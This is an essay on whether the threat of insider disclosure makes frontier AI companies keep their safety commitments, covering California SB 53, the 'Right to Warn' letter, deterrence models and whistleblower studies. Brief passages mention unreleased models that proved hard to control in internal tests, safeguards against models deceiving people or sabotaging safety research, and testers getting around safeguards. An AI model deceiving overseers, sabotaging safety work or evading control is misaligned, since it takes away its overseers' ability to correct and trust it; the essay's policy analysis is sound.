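# Whether the threat of insider disclosure makes AI companies keep their safety commitments

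## AI companies' safety commitments and the people who can check them

A frontier AI company trains AI models at or near the limit of what such models can currently do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. These companies have promised, at first voluntarily and now partly under legal duty, to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, and hold a model back if the danger is too great. Most of this work takes place inside the company, so employees can often tell whether it is keeping its promises, while regulators, journalists and customers usually have to take its word. Employees may therefore act as a check on their employers, perhaps even if none of them ever discloses anything.

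Governments define frontier AI in different ways. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) cover general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The law's heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

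### What the companies promise

A safety commitment is a company's stated promise, voluntary or required by law, about how it will test, secure, release or use its models. A breach is conduct that breaks such a promise. Anthropic published the first full policy setting out such commitments in September 2023. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish their own. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published policies by December 2025.

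Most of these policies centre on a conditional rule. The company defines a capability threshold, which is an ability that would make a model seriously dangerous, and tests its models for it. If a model has that ability, the company must put certain safeguards in place before going further. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, is the ability to give a person with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to release a model with this ability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. For more dangerous abilities, which it labels "Critical", it requires safeguards even during development.

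Nine of the twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* contain capability thresholds, and nine state how often the company will run its tests. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone who copies the weights has effectively stolen the model. Nine policies give conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

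Promises about resources are much vaguer. The companies that signed in Seoul promised "sufficient resources" to carry out their commitments, and Anthropic makes one official responsible for ensuring that resources are sufficient, but neither promise includes a figure. An outsider probably couldn't prove that a company had broken such a promise, and even a well-placed employee might struggle to.

An employee can expose a broken promise only if the company made one, so the wording of safety policies matters. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It also describes the goals in the company's published safety roadmap as "not hard commitments". An employee who revealed that Anthropic had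 not followed those recommendations or met those goals would therefore not be exposing a broken promise. The company's firm commitments are mostly procedural, such as publishing a risk report every three to six months and having an outside reviewer check about once a year whether it followed its own procedures. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, concluded that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company will not follow in practice, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

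Some of these promises have become legally binding. In June 2025, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues observed in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that a company could release a model in violation of its own safety policy, with clear risk to the public, without breaking any law. Three months later, California enacted SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and make no materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. However, this framework can be separate from a company's voluntary policy, as it is at Anthropic, so a breach of the voluntary policy is not automatically a breach of the law.

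### What an outsider can check

When a large frontier developer releases a model to the public, California law requires it to publish a report no later than the day of release. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Anyone can read the report, or notice if it is late or missing. Once the model is available, independent researchers can also run their own tests and compare the results with what the company published.

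The company may redact material from its report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, though it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The report is also the company's own account of its tests. GovAI made this point about Anthropic's risk reports and roadmap, which it considered valuable but still largely dependent on self-reporting. If a team ran a weaker version of a test than the report describes, or left out an awkward result, the published text would look much the same.

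*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that companies already use models internally, sometimes long before release, and may have strong reasons never to release the most advanced ones. The most valuable internal use is research on the next generation of models. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so internal use alone doesn't trigger a public report. Instead, the developer sends summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to a state agency, the Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. The agency must limit access to these summaries to staff who need to know, and they are exempt from California's public records law.

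Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, pointed out that neither SB 53 nor the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies what companies should disclose about internal use. They proposed that companies disclose how long internal models run without a human steering them, what share of the models' changes to the training process human experts review, which uses the company prohibits, and who has access. This list gives a fair idea of what outsiders currently don't know. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) noted that when a public product misbehaves, people notice and the company often improves it in response, but internal use produces no comparable signal.

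Anthropic goes further than the law by undertaking to publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks, of certain kinds, than those it has already analysed in public. But Anthropic makes that determination itself, and the public cannot inspect the models it judges to fall below that threshold. Its staff are better placed to check, because the policy provides for at least 200 employees to receive the unredacted risk reports. Anthropic notes that these employees "will be in a position to raise concerns" if they think the public version leaves out too much, so it already counts its own staff among the checks on what it publishes.

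It is hard for outsiders to judge how much AI companies keep hidden. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at the two companies. The sources described unreleased models that were far more powerful than anything on the market and had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. The sources voiced fears about what executives would do but did not document a breach, and readers cannot tell from the article whether those fears are justified.

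Systematic attempts to grade companies on their commitments face the same difficulty. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used public evidence to grade sixteen companies on how well they had carried out the 2023 White House voluntary commitments on AI. The average score for public reporting was 64%, with Apple at 14% and Anthropic at 100%. Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned any credit for sharing information with government. Some of the other fourteen may have broken that promise, and some may have kept it without publicizing it. Public evidence can't show which companies did which, but people who work at them might be able to tell.

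### Insiders and disclosure

An insider is a current or former employee, contractor or director with non-public knowledge of a company's conduct. Even senior people may not have such knowledge. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, has said that the company did not tell the board before it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Disclosure means that an insider passes such knowledge, with or without permission, to anyone outside the company, including regulators, evaluators, legislators, journalists and the public. Forms of disclosure differ widely in who controls the information and what the insider risks.

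In authorized sharing, the company itself gives outsiders access. Anthropic let David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spend three weeks attacking some of its internal monitoring and security systems. Charnock and colleagues report that Rein found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their safeguards, and the testers found ways around them. Such sharing can expose real faults, but its weakness as a check is that the company chooses who gets access and what they may see.

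An insider can also go to a regulator without asking the company. Under SB 53, members of the public may report serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and the EU's AI Act gives people a right to complain to a market surveillance authority. Information reported this way may never become public. But whistleblower laws typically protect people only if they follow an approved procedure and report a kind of wrongdoing the law covers, as Bommasani and colleagues explain.

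Insiders who leak to the press reach the public directly, and Mills's article shows how much can come out that way. They usually stay anonymous, which makes their claims harder to assess. Speaking openly has its own risks. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 twenty House Democrats pressed OpenAI to protect whistleblowers after it had fired safety researchers.

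Others wait until they have left to speak out. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that similar resignations had happened before, but this time key staff who remained at the company publicly endorsed the concern. Such a warning is disclosure only if it reveals non-public information about what the company has done. A former employee's opinion of the industry may carry weight, but it does not show whether a company has kept a particular commitment.

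### The "Right to Warn" letter

The best-known statement of the case for insiders dates from June 2024, about two weeks after the Seoul summit. OpenAI was then in a dispute over the papers it asked departing employees to sign. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* noted that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just retreated from a policy that threatened the stock of those who did not cooperate. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, had joined OpenAI hoping it would invest more in safety research as its systems grew more capable, but concluded that it had not. VentureBeat reported that he gave up vested equity to be free to criticise the company.

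On June 4 Kokotajlo and twelve others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and the other two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name and six anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

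The signatories argued that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do, how good their protective measures are, and how likely various harms might be. The companies had only weak obligations to share any of this with governments and "none with civil society". Until governments could oversee the companies effectively, employees were among the few people able to hold them to account, and confidentiality agreements stood in the way. Ordinary whistleblower protection did not help much, since it concentrates on illegal acts and many of the risks in question were not yet regulated. The signatories asked companies to commit to four things:

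1. To make or enforce no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risk, and not to punish such criticism by withholding financial benefits that a person has already earned.
2. To set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support a culture of open criticism, in which employees may also raise concerns in public so long as they protect trade secrets.
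4. Not to retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risk after other processes have failed.

OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee that included board members. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* reported that the company also stressed confidentiality, since unauthorised disclosures could help malicious actors, including countries trying to overtake the United States. The first reply does not fully answer the complaint, because an internal hotline still leaves employees talking to the organisation whose conduct worries them. The confidentiality argument is stronger, and the signatories had partly conceded it by accepting that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one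 exists. The two sides still disagreed about who decides whether the process is adequate or has failed.

Since then, SB 53 has come to require large developers to publish at least a summary of their risk assessments for released models. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement terms to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly, which is close to the first request. It also keeps an anonymous channel for reports of noncompliance, but these go to company officials and, in some cases, a board member. The signatories had wanted them to go to regulators and an independent body as well. Anthropic's list of governance measures includes nothing like the fourth request.

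The signatories were mainly concerned with employees who have already seen something wrong and want to speak out. But before a company's leaders decide whether to skip a test or cut a safety team's budget, they know that an employee might disclose it. Can that possibility change their decision, and what else does it lead them to do?

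## How a threat of disclosure can work when nobody discloses

If leaders keep a safety commitment because an employee might expose a breach, there is no breach to expose. The threat has changed the company's conduct without any disclosure, and an outsider would see nothing unusual.

The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence when its expected utility is higher than that of any other use of their time and resources. Expected utility is the sum of the values (U) a person puts on the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If an offence brings in Y, the chance of conviction is p, and the punishment is equivalent to losing f, then its expected utility is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y). A higher chance of conviction or a harsher punishment lowers this sum, so fewer people should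 offend. On this view, offenders have much the same motives as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different amounts.

Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2015), in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, applied the idea to employers to explain why tax compliance in rich countries is so high when audits are rare and penalties low. They argue that a large firm needs accurate records to run well, that many employees use those records, and that any one of those employees could show the government the real figures. In their model, a large enough firm therefore pays its taxes in full, so its employees have nothing to report.

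### Deterrence and what follows a breach

Disclosing a broken commitment can have several effects. Outsiders learn of the breach (detection), the company may fix the problem (correction), and the company or its leaders may suffer for the breach (punishment). Deterrence happens earlier, when leaders decide against a breach because they expect such effects. Some of these effects can occur without the others. For example, a company might run a skipped test after a newspaper reports the omission, but lose no customers, money or staff. The disclosure would have led to detection and correction, but leaders at other companies would learn that they can skip tests with little penalty.

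Nobody can measure deterrence by counting disclosures, because a year without any could mean either that companies kept their commitments or that they broke them and their employees were too afraid to say so.

Specific deterrence is restraint in a company that someone has already exposed or accused. According to Newswise, Jaron Wilde of the University of Iowa found that firms facing whistleblower complaints misreported their finances less than similar firms for at least two years afterwards. General deterrence is restraint in companies that nobody has exposed, because somebody might. Either can exist without the other. The US National Institute of Justice reports no evidence that a harsher experience of prison makes people less likely to offend again, but this doesn't show whether the prospect of prison deters anyone else. The case for insiders as a check on AI companies rests mainly on general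 deterrence, because specific deterrence begins only after an exposure or accusation, and even one breach may be unacceptable if the model is dangerous enough.

### The argument in six premises

The argument that this threat makes companies keep their commitments runs as follows:

1. If the company broke a safety commitment, some insiders would know.
2. Leaders expect that one of those insiders might disclose it.
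3. Leaders expect outsiders to believe the insider.
4. Exposure would cost the company more than the breach gains.
5. Leaders weigh this cost before they act.
6. Keeping the commitment is the cheapest way to avoid the cost.

The strength of the threat depends on how likely disclosure is, how likely outsiders are to believe it, and how much it would hurt the company. One factor can make up for another, so a company may fear an unlikely disclosure if it would be ruinous. But the size of the penalty makes no difference if leaders never think about disclosure, or if they have an easier way to avoid the penalty than keeping their commitments.

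Premise 1 looks fairly safe, since people have to plan the tests and approve the release. However, employees can together know all the relevant facts without any one of them knowing that the company has broken a promise. One engineer may know that a test took two days, while a colleague on the policy team may know that the company promised a more thorough one, and the two may never discuss it.

One objection to premise 2 is that leaders might reasonably expect their staff to keep quiet. Employees often own stock in the company, depend on it for their careers and share its leaders' view of the world. In Kleven and colleagues' model, a firm would evade all its taxes if every employee could commit in advance never to report. But they doubt that real firms can count on such silence, because an employee may fall out with the employer, a new recruit may have moral objections, or somebody may reveal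 the true figures by mistake. Leaders have to be confident that everyone who knows will keep quiet, including people they haven't hired yet.

Premise 3, that outsiders would believe the insider, is harder to defend. Kleven and colleagues assume that the government can verify whatever an employee reveals, because the firm's true accounts exist and an audit will find them. They consider these records as essential to their result as the number of employees. Safety work at an AI company also leaves records, but whether a test was thorough enough is often a matter of judgement, and the company can reply that the employee did not have all the information.

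The objection to premise 4 is that a company can gain a great deal by breaching a commitment. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some internal work on its Astra model until it could introduce stronger security controls. OpenAI had concluded that the model might be capable of sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. It said that raising its security standards had taken "substantial engineering work". A company in a close race may value a few months' lead at more than any penalty it is likely to face.

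Premise 5 assumes that somebody makes a decision. Many breaches probably happen without one, as when a team facing a deadline shortens a test and nobody asks whether the shorter version still satisfies the policy. Becker's theory doesn't require people to calculate quickly or know everything, but it does require them to respond to the consequences of what they do. Those consequences may also fall mostly on someone other than the person who decides. A manager may get the credit for an early launch, while shareholders bear most of the cost of a scandal two years later. Kleven and colleagues mention a model by Crocker and Slemrod in which penalties on managers reduce tax evasion more than penalties on shareholders do.

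Defensive secrecy, meaning steps that make disclosure less likely without improving conduct, is an objection to premise 6. A company that fears exposure can keep its commitment, or it can make sure that nobody is able or willing to expose it. Kleven and colleagues noticed the same problem in their model. When each employee knows only whether the firm has misreported their own pay, the firm can still cheat on behalf of a few of its best-paid people. They compare this to illegal tax shelters, which only a handful of accountants may understand, and conclude that firms planning to evade tax have an incentive to limit the flow of information. The other five objections imply that the threat may be too weak to matter. This one is more troubling because a strong threat gives a company more reason to be secretive.

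### Putting numbers on the threat

Suppose that n insiders know about a breach, and that each will disclose it with probability p, whatever the others do. The chance that any one of them stays silent is 1 − p, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)^n. This gives two formulas:

Chance of disclosure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Expected cost = chance of disclosure × chance that outsiders believe it × loss if they do

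In an invented example, breaking a safety commitment would gain a company $100 million, and 40 people would know about it. Each has a 3% chance of disclosing it, outsiders would believe a disclosure half the time, and the company would then lose $500 million. Although each person will almost certainly say nothing, the chance that at least one speaks is about 70%. The expected cost is about $176 million, so the breach does not pay. The expected cost equals the gain when the chance of disclosure is 40%, and it takes at least 17 informed people to reach that chance.

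| Version of the example | Chance of disclosure | Expected cost | Does the breach pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above: 40 people, 3% each, 50% belief | 70% | $176 million | No |
| 80 people know | 91% | $228 million | No |
| 17 people know | 40% | $101 million | No |
| 16 people know | 39% | $96 million | Yes |
| Each person's chance is 1% | 33% | $83 million | Yes |
| Outsiders believe 25% of the time | 70% | $88 million | Yes |

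Each additional insider adds less deterrence than the one before. Doubling the group from 40 to 80 adds only $52 million to the expected cost of a breach, because disclosure was already likely with 40. No number of insiders could raise that cost above $250 million, which is the expected cost when disclosure is certain and outsiders believe it half the time. If the breach were worth $300 million to the company, only a larger loss for the company or a more believable accuser could deter it.

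Kleven and colleagues use the same expression for the chance that somebody reveals the truth, and derive from it how large a firm must be to stay honest. If the fine is half the tax evaded and each employee has a 1% chance of revealing the evasion, their model predicts that firms with at least 110 employees will be honest and smaller ones will cheat.

The 3% figure is far above the estimates in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), which range from about 0.0004% to 0.0245% per person per year. Grimes based these estimates on three secrets that did come out: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from men with syphilis, and unsound forensic work at the FBI. Grimes added time to the formula, so the chance of exposure after t years is 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^n)), where p is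 now each person's chance per year. Even at the highest estimated rate, the chance that any of 40 people would disclose in a given year is only about 1%, and the expected cost of the breach would be around $2.4 million.

But Grimes chose high figures for how many people knew, to get a lower bound on how often people leak. The figure for the FBI scandal was 500, although only 28 agents worked on the hair analysis at its centre. With 28 people, the same method gives 0.44% a year, or 2.6% over the six years before the scandal broke, which is close to the figure in the example. However, all three secrets came out, and including secrets that people have kept would lower the rates. A 3% chance over several years therefore seems possible for people who know the details of a breach, but 3% within a few months would be high.

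Deterrence depends on leaders' own estimate of these chances, which may be badly wrong. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, reviewed research on how the perceived risk of punishment affects crime and concluded that the perceived certainty of punishment matters most. Becker started from the common observation that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment. Risk-averse people would respond more to severity, so he concluded that offenders must, on balance, like risk. If the people who run AI companies also like risk, making disclosure more likely would restrain them more than raising the penalty by the same proportion.

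### When insiders do not decide independently

The formula for the chance of disclosure is correct only if each insider decides independently. Colleagues talk to each other, have the same managers and read the same news, so this is unlikely to be quite true. If the 40 people belonged to four teams of ten, and everyone in a team did whatever its most respected member did, the company would face only four independent decisions. The chance of disclosure would fall from 70% to 11%, and the expected cost to $29 million.

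Shared morale has a milder effect. Suppose morale is equally likely to be good or bad. When it's good, nobody would disclose anything, and when it's bad, each person has a 6% chance of doing so. Each person's average chance is still 3%, but the chance that anyone discloses drops to 46%. The expected cost is $114 million, so the breach still doesn't pay on average. But leaders who can tell that morale is good face no risk of disclosure.

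Employees who act together may be easier to believe. A company would find it harder to dismiss an accusation from thirteen colleagues, the number who signed the "Right to Warn" letter, than from one. So although links between insiders can make disclosure rarer, they can also make it more damaging.

Insiders may also stay silent because each hopes that another will speak. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed this as a game in which one volunteer is enough to benefit the whole group, but whoever volunteers gives something up. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, extended the game to groups in which only some people care enough to act. In this model, a person who cares enough always acts when alone, but in a group also considers how likely it is that someone else will act.

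This could undo the result of the 40-person example. Suppose 3% is now the share of employees who would disclose the breach if it were entirely up to them. If every willing employee speaks, each can expect a 70% chance that at least one of the other 39 employees will speak too. Speaking is then worthwhile only if what they would lose by it, c, is less than about 30% of b, the value they place on the breach coming out. If c is higher, willing employees will sometimes stay silent, and under Campos-Mercade's equations the chance of disclosure among n employees is 1 − (c/b)^(n/(n − 1)). If c is 70% of b, that chance is 31%. The expected cost of the breach then falls to $77 million, and the breach becomes profitable. Telling more employees would not make disclosure more likely, because each would rely a little more on the rest.

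Campos-Mercade tested the model on 378 people, who could each pay €3 to make sure that another participant received €5. People who had paid when they alone could help were less likely to pay in a group of three if they had reason to expect that others would. 60% paid when they knew that most of their potential partners had earlier refused, but only 40% paid when they knew that most had paid. In 48 of 80 earlier experiments on helping strangers, a stranger was more likely to get help from a group than from a lone bystander, and in the other 32 less likely. Campos-Mercade concluded that a group of witnesses is more likely than a single witness to report malpractice if few of them are willing to risk retaliation, and less likely if most are.

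Probably few employees of AI companies are willing to risk their careers, so a large informed group should worry leaders more than a single witness would, but less than the simple formula suggests.

Whether insiders wait for someone else to speak may depend on their motive for speaking. In a bargaining experiment, Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019), in *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*, found that about 60% of insiders revealed the truth when nobody else could. When a second insider could also reveal it and neither stood to gain, the share fell to 20%. If two such insiders decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks is 36%, lower than the 60% for a single insider. But insiders who would make money by speaking were not deterred by the presence of a second insider, so a reward might solve much of the problem.

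### Leaders with strong convictions or short horizons

Some leaders may break a commitment because they think it is right. The reasoning behind Anthropic's revised policy could lead someone to this view. In GovAI's summary, less responsible companies could take the lead if Anthropic slowed down to put safeguards in place and its competitors did not. A leader who accepts this could see a breach as good for the world as well as for the company, and might expect outsiders to agree once they heard the reasons. To that leader, the breach looks more valuable and exposure less damaging. Employees who share the leader's view are also less likely to disclose.

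The threat can still affect a sincere leader, because anyone with a good defence for breaking a commitment can offer it in public beforehand. Anthropic's old policy did this with a clause that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent ones. The company would then press the US government to regulate. A leader who prefers to break the rule quietly may well doubt that the defence would persuade anyone. Fear of disclosure might not make a sincere leader keep the original promise, but it could push them to abandon it openly.

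Leaders who care little about the future are harder to deter. The gain from a breach usually comes at once, while exposure may take years. The scandals that Grimes studied took between 6 and 25 years to come out. Suppose exposure in the 40-person example would come after six years, and leaders discount future costs by 10% a year. The expected cost of $176 million is then equivalent to about $99 million today, just under the gain from the breach. If exposure took 25 years, it would be equivalent to $16 million. An executive may ignore the cost altogether if they expect to have left by then, or if they think a single company will win the race to build advanced AI within two or three years. An insider who might call a regulator within days is therefore a much better deterrent than one who might disclose the breach years later.

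### Vaguer and fewer promises

An insider can't expose a breach if nobody can tell whether one has occurred. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, and therefore California law, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated this model as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity and said it was activating the associated safeguards. According to the Midas Project, these should have included protections against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework requires such protections only if a model can also act autonomously over long periods, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous".

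Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents this episode as part of a pattern in which companies set aside commitments that conflict with a release. OpenAI's defence may have been sincere, but any company with a loosely worded policy could use it. The argument was mostly about what the rule meant, so an insider might not have settled it by disclosing more facts about the model. They could have helped more by revealing how OpenAI's staff had understood the rule before there was a model to release.

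If exposure hurts a company only when its promise is clear, a company that fears exposure has a reason to make vague promises. Vague wording makes outsiders less likely to accept that the company broke a promise, which weakens every potential accuser's case. But not all vagueness is evasive. Anthropic (2026) found it much harder than expected to tell whether its models had crossed the thresholds in its policy. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't easily argue that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high, and a longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive.

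A company can also promise less. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. GovAI argues that this commitment had made releasing a model without adequate safeguards a greater risk to Anthropic's reputation. GovAI expects a weaker reaction now if Anthropic says in a published report that the risk is unacceptably high but defends the release anyway.

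Anthropic attributed the change to the ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that a single company would struggle to meet. It did not cite fear of insiders. It had also considered defining its future safeguards to make compliance easy, but decided this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Still, any company that expects to miss a target has the same incentive to withdraw it, whether it fears exposure by an employee or by anyone else.

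Withdrawing a promise also draws criticism. Zvi's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think the revision amounts to breaking its commitments. They were able to object because Anthropic made the change in public. Anthropic put four versions of the policy into effect between February 24 and May 26, 2026, and publishes marked-up copies that show the changes. A company that changed its policy without announcing it would face less criticism, at least until somebody compared the texts.

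How much the public loses depends on what the company would have done if the promise had stayed in writing. If the company would have broken it anyway, the public loses little. But an ambitious promise can make a company try harder. Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to develop better ways to block content that could help people make chemical and biological weapons.

The threat of disclosure could discourage companies from making promises of this kind, because they can't be sure of keeping them. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that it will miss an ambitious target, and that missing it would have the expected cost of $176 million from the earlier example. Making the promise then costs the company about $53 million on average. Unless it gains at least that much from the trust of customers, employees and governments, or from the extra effort the promise produces, it is better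 off saying nothing. SB 53 doesn't allow large developers to say nothing, but stricter state enforcement of a company's written commitments gives it more reason to write only what it is sure to do.

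## What makes the threat credible

The threat of disclosure is credible only if an insider is willing to speak, has evidence, and can convince someone able to punish the company. Legislators can influence all three conditions, but so far they have done more to protect insiders than to make the consequences of exposure more serious for companies.

### Willingness to speak

Most of what researchers know about whistleblowers comes from industries other than AI. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) randomly sampled 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Beri and Baker typically spent 90 minutes to three hours per case on interviews and press reports to work out what the person knew, why they spoke and what happened to them.

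At least 87% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. At least a third also had a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive, though few of them could have claimed a reward. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation; Beri and Baker give ranges where the record of some cases was unclear. Employers unjustly dismissed 20–30%, and speaking out damaged the careers of 43–57%. Many had hesitated because they feared retaliation, expected colleagues to disapprove, or doubted that anyone would act on what they said.

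If conscience is the usual motive, a company can't count on generous pay to keep everybody quiet. But all 30 people in the sample spoke out and got attention. Beri and Baker acknowledge this bias, and tried to reduce it by looking for information about colleagues who had stayed silent. Most of those colleagues may have had a conscience too. A chief executive still can't use the study to estimate how likely a given employee is to speak, which is p in the formula for the chance of disclosure.

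Only four of the 30 people sought anonymity, probably because the sample consists of famous cases and anonymous sources are less likely to become famous. Beri and Baker suggest that stress also played a part, since many whistleblowers were too distressed to plan carefully. All four who sought anonymity obtained it at first, but two later lost it. Leaders of AI companies should expect much more than 13% of disclosures to be anonymous, given how many unnamed employees already talk to reporters.

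People at AI companies may have more to lose than most whistleblowers. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing OpenAI's non-disparagement terms, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Beri and Baker write that the industry is small and close-knit, so a person who speaks out may lose friends as well as future employers. High pay can also make speaking out easier, because a researcher who has already earned several million dollars can afford to lose a job.

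### Proof

At least 90% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. This may be partly because people who know only part of what happened rarely convince anyone, and so never appear on a list of notable cases. An employee of an AI company would usually need test logs, internal messages or drafts of a safety report to show what happened.

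California's SB 53 requires companies to keep some of this evidence. If a company redacts a document it must publish, it has to keep the unredacted information for five years, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). An insider who thinks a redaction hides a bad test result can therefore tell an investigator where to look. However, the rule doesn't cover a result that the company never put in the document.

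The insider also needs a legal way to hand over the evidence, because disclosing trade secrets can lead to a lawsuit or criminal charges. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that, since 2016, US federal law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover giving the file to a journalist, so someone who goes to the press may have to choose between making a claim without documents and taking a serious legal risk.

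An outside evaluator can sometimes test an employee's claim without documents. Bommasani and colleagues recommend both whistleblower protections and legal safe harbours for third-party evaluators, and the two work well together. If an employee says that a safeguard doesn't work, an evaluator with access to the model can try to get round it. The result is evidence in its own right, so the employee may never have to come forward publicly.

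### Belief, intimidation and silence

Often nobody can verify a report without first opening an investigation. The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel studied this situation in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). Their model has a regulator, a potential wrongdoer and one person who can see what the wrongdoer does. In the case of an AI company, it works as follows:

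1. The regulator decides how likely it is to investigate if the employee reports a breach, and how likely if the employee reports nothing.
2. The company threatens to punish the employee if an investigation takes place.
3. The employee sees whether the company commits a breach, and privately decides whether to report it.
4. The company never sees the report. It sees only whether the regulator investigates, and carries out its threat if so.

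If the regulator investigates only when it receives a report, any investigation proves to the company that the employee talked. A severe enough threat of punishment then keeps the employee silent, so there is no investigation. The company never has to punish anybody, so it loses nothing by making the threat. The regulator receives no complaints, just as it would if the company were honest. A regulator that responds more eagerly to reports can therefore receive none.

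Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that the regulator has to sometimes investigate without a report and sometimes not act on one, so that its behaviour reveals less about whether an employee has spoken. As a simplified example, suppose a company punishes the employee whenever it is investigated. The employee gains 3 points from speaking, through a clear conscience or a reward, and loses 10 if punished. If the regulator investigates every report and nothing else, speaking raises the chance of punishment from zero to 100%. The expected loss is 10 points, so the employee says nothing. If the regulator instead investigates half of the companies it has heard nothing about and three-quarters of those it receives a report on, speaking raises the chance of punishment only from 50% to 75%. The added expected loss is 2.5 points, which is less than the 3 gained, so the employee speaks.

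Carrying out its threat would also hurt the company more, because it would now have to punish employees who may have said nothing. The drawback is that the regulator investigates many honest companies and leaves a quarter of the reports uninvestigated. Regular audits would give employees much of the same cover with less of a drawback. If an outside reviewer visits every year anyway, an employee can tell the reviewer which records to ask for, and the company can't infer much from the visit.

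The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of conduct, since better protection can increase it even while misconduct falls. SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymised totals of employees' reports each year, starting January 1, 2027. If the first total is close to zero, it will be almost no evidence of whether AI companies keep their commitments.

Unlike in the model, when 40 people at an AI company know about a breach, the company may not know which of them to punish. If it punished all 40, it would lose a good part of its staff and probably create new accusers. The model applies best when very few people know about the breach, or when the details in a report reveal who wrote it.

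### What exposure costs the company

A damaged reputation hurts a company most when it needs other people to trust its word. An AI company that promotes itself as careful has more to lose from a broken safety commitment than one that has never claimed to be. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that companies now see some regulation as inevitable and concentrate on shaping it. Legislators would probably also listen less to a company that had just broken its own rules. But if they responded with a stricter law, it would apply to competitors as well, so the company's relative position might hardly change.

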